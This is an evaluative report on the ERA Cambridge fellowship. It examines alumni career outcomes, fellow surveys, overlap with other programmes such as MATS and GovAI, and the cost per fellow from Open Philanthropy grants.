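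Some alumni, particularly from the early cohorts, went to work outside AI. Sarah Weiler, a 2022 fellow, came to ERA from a master's degree in international relations and spent the summer comparing ways to reduce nuclear risk. By late 2023 she was a data scientist at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, working on early warning of conflicts within countries outside the EU. She is not among the 27 alumni ERA chose for their work on AI, but her job is close to the fellowship's original purpose.

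After Weiler finished her project, staff from two organisations that study global catastrophes approached her about working together on nuclear risk. She thought this would have been very unlikely without the fellowship, but she did not say the same of her job at the Commission.

### Jobs that fellows already had

The alumni page lists Patel as having gone on to work at UK AISI and Alejandro Ortega at Apollo Research, a company that tests AI models for deception. Both had ties to these employers before the fellowship ended. ERA's summer 2024 profile of Patel describes him as already working with UK AISI's safeguards team. Davies, another fellow, had founded that team and may have helped Patel get the job, though nothing in the profile suggests this. Ortega was "about to begin" a six-month placement at Apollo.

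Carson Ezell is a simpler case. ERA lists him at Harvard, where he was an undergraduate when he did the 2024 fellowship.

The fellowship may still have had an effect. Ortega's placement should have ended by early 2025 and ERA still lists him at Apollo, so he may have been offered a longer job there, and his research in Cambridge could have helped. But the fellowship can't have caused an arrangement made before it began, and someone who saw only the alumni page would credit ERA with all three.

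### Fellows who became research managers

ERA describes two of its 16 current research managers as former fellows. Jacob Davies manages technical governance projects and advises a British think tank's project on loss of control over AI. Jake Charnock manages governance projects and has also been a fellow at MATS. Neither is on the alumni page. O'Brien had expected to become a research manager in the winter of 2025–26, but ERA doesn't list him among its current or former managers, so it isn't clear whether he did.

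Delaney and Moritz von Knebel are on the alumni page and among the former managers, and both have since moved to policy institutes. The fellowship's effect on their careers is particularly hard to isolate, because employers may have cared more about their time managing other people's research than about one summer project. Counting returning fellows' jobs at ERA as placements also makes its record look slightly better than it is, since ERA created those jobs itself.

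### Fellowships before and after ERA

The best evidence that does not depend on which alumni ERA chose to name comes from Christopher Clay. He checked by hand the profiles of 647 current and former fellows from nine programmes, including 84 from ERA, to see how many had done more than one fellowship.

| Programme | People | Another fellowship before | Another fellowship after |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERA | 84 | 8 (9.5%) | 17 (20.2%) |
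| GovAI | 118 | 15 (12.7%) | 12 (10.2%) |
| MATS | 218 | 33 (15.1%) | 15 (6.9%) |
| All nine | 647 | 80 (12.4%) | 72 (11.1%) |

Clay suggested that ERA is an earlier-stage programme than the others and feeds people into them. This surprised him because he thought ERA was about as prestigious and competitive as most of them. A commenter who had applied to several of the programmes was less surprised and had always thought of MATS and GovAI as more senior.

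The number who went on to another fellowship supports him. In the other eight programmes combined, 9.8% of participants did so. At that rate, about 8 of the 84 ERA fellows would have done another fellowship, but 17 did, and chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap. The evidence on what people did beforehand is much weaker. If ERA had matched the other eight programmes, about 11 of its fellows would have already done a fellowship, instead of 8, and that difference could easily be luck.

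For each pair of programmes, Clay also counted the people who had attended both. He found 13 for ERA and GovAI, tied for the most of any pair in his data, and 6 for ERA and MATS. The counts don't distinguish which programme came first, so they can't establish that people tend to move from ERA to GovAI. Brewer did, and the four alumni at GovAI make it plausible that others did too.

Some people need about six months of funding and mentoring to change careers, as another commenter pointed out, and two fellowships in a row provide that. Others may take a second fellowship because they could not find a job. Clay's data do not show which reason applied. He thought that having more than 10% of fellows do another fellowship was not very efficient.

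The 84 fellows in the data are also well short of the roughly 120 people who had been ERA fellows by the end of summer 2025, and those who left the field may be harder to find. Recent fellows had less time to start another programme, so a programme with many of them would look less like a feeder for others than it is. Most ERA cohorts in the data came before its recent shift towards more experienced applicants, who may need a second fellowship less.

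### Who works at frontier labs

In reply to a commenter, Clay also estimated that 4.5% of fellows, or around 30 people, worked for the companies building the most advanced AI. This leaves out anyone on a lab's safety team, where one would expect many alumni of safety fellowships to work. Clay produced the estimate quickly and offered to revisit it. It covers all nine programmes, which differ a great deal (Tarbell, for instance, trains journalists), so we can't use it to work out how many ERA alumni are at frontier labs.

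ERA itself names no alumnus at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. It had no obvious reason to leave people on their safety teams off a list of alumni working to reduce AI risk, so there were probably few when it compiled the list. But it may have preferred not to advertise them, because some people in the field think the labs are creating the danger. The closest match is Dennis's reported job in AI governance at Microsoft, which trains its own models and is a major investor in OpenAI.

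## What surveys and evaluations show about the fellowship's effect

The available evidence is a few surveys of ERA's fellows, a rough estimate of how many alumni stayed in the field, and some profiles and testimonials. These suggest that most fellows arrived already committed to this kind of work and that the people they met were among the main benefits. No public comparison exists between fellows and similar people who did not take part, so the evidence can't be used to estimate how many careers the fellowship changed.

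### The 2022 joint survey

In 2022 CERI and two similar programmes, SERI at Stanford and CHERI in Switzerland, jointly surveyed their 78 fellows. The organisers sent questionnaires at the start, middle and end of the summer. At least one was answered by 68 fellows, but only 50 answered the last. To stay anonymous, each fellow made up a code that linked their answers. Many skipped a round or failed to reproduce their code, so the organisers could match only 25 people's final answers to their first ones. The person who analysed the results had also helped design CERI's application process.

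In one survey question, fellows estimated how likely they were to spend at least five years in a job closely related to reducing existential risk. The average was about 0.8 at the start, which left little room for an increase, and it did not measurably rise. A small rise would also have been hard to detect with so few people. For example, if the changes in individual answers had a standard deviation of 0.15, the margin of error on the average change among 25 people would be about 0.06. The programmes could then have raised the average by five percentage points without the survey detecting it.

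The 0.8 average covers all three programmes. Swiss fellows started about one standard deviation below the others, so the Cambridge average was probably somewhat higher than 0.8. Swiss fellows' answers also changed more, in both directions. CHERI had chosen some applicants who knew little about existential risk because it thought it could make more difference to them. About two thirds of fellows in a separate University of Chicago programme that summer were new to the subject, and its organiser saw a dramatic increase in how important the newcomers thought the work was. CERI, with about 27 applicants per place, acknowledged that it might have selected more for prior interest, which would have left less room for its fellows' views to change.

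Fellows rated their gain in research skills at 5.7 out of 10 on average, where 5 was what they would expect from an academic research internship of the same length, though some may never have done one. But on average they felt no more comfortable about taking on a research project of a year or more than they had at the start. Many became slightly more comfortable and a few much less so. The organisers had asked the same question about entrepreneurial projects as a rough control, and comfort with those rose more in all three programmes. Fellows may have learned a lot and also discovered how hard research is, or they may have overrated what they had learned. Mentors' opinions might have helped to settle this, but the survey covered only fellows.

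The first questionnaire also asked what fellows would have done if the programme had rejected them. The most common answers across the three programmes were:

- an internship unrelated to existential risk
- research or study on their own
- nothing related to their career
- a job in the effective altruism movement that did not concern existential risk.

This is the best public evidence that the fellowships led to research that would not otherwise have happened that summer. It is weaker evidence about careers, because someone who spends a summer at a bank can still go into AI safety the next year.

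Most CERI fellows credited themselves with more than half of their project idea, while almost all the Stanford fellows credited themselves with less than half. CERI fellows also enjoyed their programme more, by about one point out of ten, probably because nearly all of them worked in person. Enjoyment doesn't reliably indicate learning, though. One CERI fellow reported losing 200 hours to organisational problems and rated their gain in research skills 1 out of 10, but their enjoyment 7 out of 10.

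The survey's nearest thing to a comparison group was the fellows who worked remotely, most of whom were at Stanford. On average they felt able to ask four other fellows for a career favour, compared with about ten for fellows who had spent at least some time together. They expected to keep in touch with two others, compared with five. People who accept remote places may differ in other ways, but bringing fellows to one city plausibly gives them more contacts.

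### ERA's figures from 2023

In its 2023 theory of change, ERA rated its confidence in eight assumptions. It gave a "low" rating only to the assumption that fellows would stay engaged in existential risk research after the fellowship. ERA estimated that roughly 80% of alumni were still doing relevant work and roughly 60% direct research, based on "some personal contact and rough googling". It explained in a footnote that the "low" rating reflected a lack of evidence more than fundamental doubts.

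Only about 30 people had finished the fellowship by then, so 80% would be around 24 people and 60% around 18. ERA did not say how many alumni it had traced, and people who leave a field tend to lose touch with its organisations. The 80% included people building up the research community, and most alumni were still studying, so some of the "relevant work" may have been a dissertation or a student group.

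ERA also asked the 2023 fellows to rate the programme, and its review of that summer's events reported average scores out of ten of 8.4 for gaining knowledge, 7.1 for research skills and 7.7 for the events themselves. ERA thought research skills scored lower because it had offered too little training in methods. It had tried to offer more, but found this difficult because a technical AI project and a study of treaties need different skills. Fellows with little experience of existential risk gained the most from the two-day introduction.

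The 7.1 in 2023 is not evidence of improvement over the previous year's 5.7. The 2022 question compared the programme with an academic internship, but ERA mentioned no such comparison for the 2023 scores, which seem to measure satisfaction. ERA also did not report how many fellows answered.

### What the 80% can and cannot show

When fellows arrived, they expected, on average, about an 80% chance of a career in existential risk, and ERA later estimated that about 80% of its alumni were doing relevant work. These figures would look the same if the fellowship had changed nobody's career, so the high share of alumni in the field is not evidence that the fellowship put them there.

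But the match doesn't show that the fellowship had no effect. One figure is a forecast by fellows from three programmes about five years of work at some point in their lives, while the other is a rough count of what Cambridge alumni were doing in 2023. The forecasts may also have been too optimistic. If only 60% of the fellows would have stayed in the field without the fellowship, 80% would be a large improvement.

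Another problem with using the forecast as a baseline is that fellows made it after the programme had accepted them, so they may already have been counting on its help. The right baseline is the chance they would have had if the programme had rejected them, and the survey had no question about that.

An unchanged average can also hide useful changes. ERA wanted fellows to find out whether the work suited them, and a fellow who learns that it doesn't may avoid spending years on it. Their leaving would lower the share who stay, even though the fellowship had served its purpose. ERA recognised this problem and asked whether, if both staying and leaving count as success, there is a reliable way to tell success from "simply rationalising all positive outcomes".

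I think the likeliest effects are on people who would have entered the field anyway.

ERA could help fellows enter the field sooner, do better work, meet useful contacts or find a different first job. Testimonials on its alumni page are consistent with this. One 2023 fellow writes that ERA "fast-tracked" a path into AI governance, and a 2024 fellow writes that it "significantly accelerated" their professional development. Several others praise the contacts they made. ERA chose these testimonials, so they can't show how common such benefits are.

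A few fellows have described something closer to a change of direction. Charlie Harrison, who studied protests against AI in 2023, told ERA that he was unsure about staying in the area for long, but that existential risk now seemed "a much more viable route". Iyngkarran Kumar credited the fellowship with his research job, and he may well be right. But he could plausibly have found a similar job without the fellowship, because he had already spent most of two years learning about AI risk, run a reading group on it and written a dissertation on the inner workings of neural networks.

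A former research manager for climate change pointed out in a 2024 comment to ERA that even when the fellowship gets someone a job, the benefit to the field depends on who would have had the job otherwise. The runner-up may have been only marginally worse, and the manager knew of a few rejected applicants who had gone on to roles like those of the AI fellows.

### How ERA used its alumni stories

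When ERA argued in 2024 for concentrating on AI, part of its evidence was that four of the six alumni it had profiled were still doing AI safety work. It added that the alumni record "says little about fellows from other cause areas". ERA had published the profiles in 2023 to help applicants judge whether the programme suited them, and had written that it did not intend them as proof of impact.

But all four had worked on AI as fellows, while the other two had studied nuclear weapons and disaster risk. "Four out of six" therefore mostly reflects how many fellows from each field ERA chose to profile.

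Moritz von Knebel replied that the AI fellows were more senior on average than the others, as far as he remembered. There were also more of them, and more AI jobs had opened up. The former climate manager said that 75% of the 2022 fellows in one of the other streams now had jobs or doctoral offers related to AI risk. This was probably the nuclear stream, which had four people on CERI's list. If so, three people who had spent their summer on nuclear risk ended up in AI, which suggests the growth of the AI field mattered more than the subject of the fellowship.

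The former climate manager accepted that AI offered more openings for junior people, and thought this supported ERA's decision on balance. But the manager also thought ERA might have had a larger effect on fellows in the other streams, who were less committed to working on existential risk when they arrived. The experience in Switzerland and Chicago makes this plausible.

### The evaluation ERA planned

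ERA does not appear to have published the impact evaluation it planned in 2023. ERA (2023) listed it among the posts it hoped to publish by the end of September, but did not commit to a schedule. In its theory of change, ERA mentioned a more rigorous set of internal targets and said it would give details in the evaluation. By the time it published the alumni stories, ERA was carrying out the evaluation in-house and said it "might" publish it. None of the six posts in the published series (ERA, 2023) is the evaluation.

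In a September 2025 advert for a programme manager, ERA claimed "high counterfactual impact" on the careers of the researchers it had supported. The manager's duties would include developing ways to measure the programme's effectiveness. ERA may have finished the 2023 evaluation and shown it only to its funder, Open Philanthropy.

Other fellowships have the same gap. Christopher Clay, who compiled the data on people who attend several fellowships, publicly asked for someone to find out what share of fellows would have entered AI safety anyway. *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* found no evidence that anyone had done so.

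### What MATS has published

MATS, the larger AI safety fellowship, has published more about its alumni. *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* (utilistrutil, 2024) reports a survey of people from the first four MATS rounds, which ran from the winter of 2021–22 to the summer of 2023. Seventy-two people answered, or 46% of all alumni from those rounds.

Of these, 49% had jobs or internships in AI alignment or control and another 29% were doing alignment research independently. More than two thirds had published alignment research, most often as a post on the forum LessWrong, and 63% had met a collaborator through the programme. When MATS asked how it had affected their publications, 78% said these "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without MATS, 10% said it had brought publication forward by more than six months, and 8% said it had made the work much better.

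Because the MATS survey gives a response rate, readers can check how much its result depends on the roughly 85 people who didn't answer. If none of them worked on alignment, the true share would be about 36% instead of 78%, and if all of them did, it would be about 90%. The true share is probably well inside that range. ERA gives no response rate for its 80% figure, so readers can't do the same calculation. The MATS survey still lacks a comparison group, and it combines "probably" with the weaker "possibly".

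A later survey of MATS alumni, from the third quarter of 2025, had 123 respondents. MATS (2026) warns that successful and engaged alumni were more likely to answer, and treats the results as an upper bound on the program's effect. Asked how MATS had helped them, 32 alumni chose research or technical skill, 30 a stronger CV, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from their mentor. MATS concluded that skills mattered less than connections and credentials, but this holds only if the last three counts are added together.

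Some of MATS's employment figures are hard to believe. For the most recent cohort, it reports that 94% of respondents work at an AI safety organisation and 100% at a frontier lab, which makes sense only if nearly all of them are counted in both categories. Publishing an evaluation at least lets outsiders find any mistakes in it.

ERA could measure the fellowship's effect better than either survey did by using records it probably already has, such as its applicants' scores from 2023. It could compare what applicants just below the cut-off in each subject are doing now with what the fellows just above it are doing. The two groups should have been similar in ability and motivation. ERA would need to combine several rounds, because one would be too small to detect anything but a large difference. Some of the rejected applicants will have joined other fellowships, but the comparison would then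 show what ERA added beyond the alternatives, which matters to a funder choosing between programmes.

### What a place costs

Open Philanthropy has been ERA's main known funder, and its grants allow a rough estimate of the cost per fellow.

| Purpose | Original grant | Revised grant | Fellows | Latest amount per fellow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2022 | $509,543 | – | 24 | about $21,200 |
| Summer 2023 | £815,760 | £661,720 | 31 | about £21,300 |
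| Summer 2024 | £809,000 | £611,738 | 28 | about £21,800 |
| Two later fellowships and a conference | £1,876,458 | – | unclear | – |

The funder's descriptions don't name the cohorts, but the dates and purposes leave little doubt about which cohorts the 2023 and 2024 grants funded. Open Philanthropy's *Existential Risks Alliance Cambridge Fellowship* describes a programme on existential risks in general, and Good Ventures' *Existential Risk Alliance — Cambridge Fellowship (2023)* (2023) dates that award to January 2023. The next grant was for a summer fellowship on AI, which ERA first ran in 2024. Open Philanthropy's *Existential Risk Alliance Cambridge AI Fellowship* gives the original amount, £809,000, and Longterm Wiki's *Existential Risk Alliance — Cambridge AI Fellowship* reproduces the funder's later text, which gives a lower amount.

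Open Philanthropy changed both amounts in April 2025, after the fellowships had ended, and gave no reason. The most likely explanation is that ERA had not spent all the money. At the original amounts, a place would have cost about £26,300 in 2023 and £28,900 in 2024.

The 2022 figure is probably too low. According to the EA Forum, CERI had received nearly $750,000 from Open Philanthropy by July 2022, about $240,000 more than the grant in the table. Some of that may have paid for the 2021 round. ERA named only Open Philanthropy as its funder for 2023, but it has not published accounts that would rule out other income or show how much of each grant went on work outside the fellowship.

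In 2023, the stipend was about £4,800, less than a quarter of the grant per head. The rest had to cover housing, food, travel, the office, staff and other expenses.

The cost per fellow is harder to work out for the most recent grant, described in Open Philanthropy's *ERA AI Fellowships 2025*. If its two fellowships were those of summer 2025 and winter 2026, they had 56 fellows in total, and the grant comes to about £33,500 per fellow. This overstates the cost because the grant also paid for a conference on technical AI governance.

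Whether the fellowship is good value at about £22,000 per fellow depends on how much it raises each person's chance of a career in the field, which nobody has measured. An increase of five percentage points would mean one additional career for every 20 fellows, at a cost of around £440,000. With an increase of 25 points, the cost would fall to under £90,000. These figures leave out any benefit to people who would have entered the field anyway, which may be most of what the fellowship achieves.
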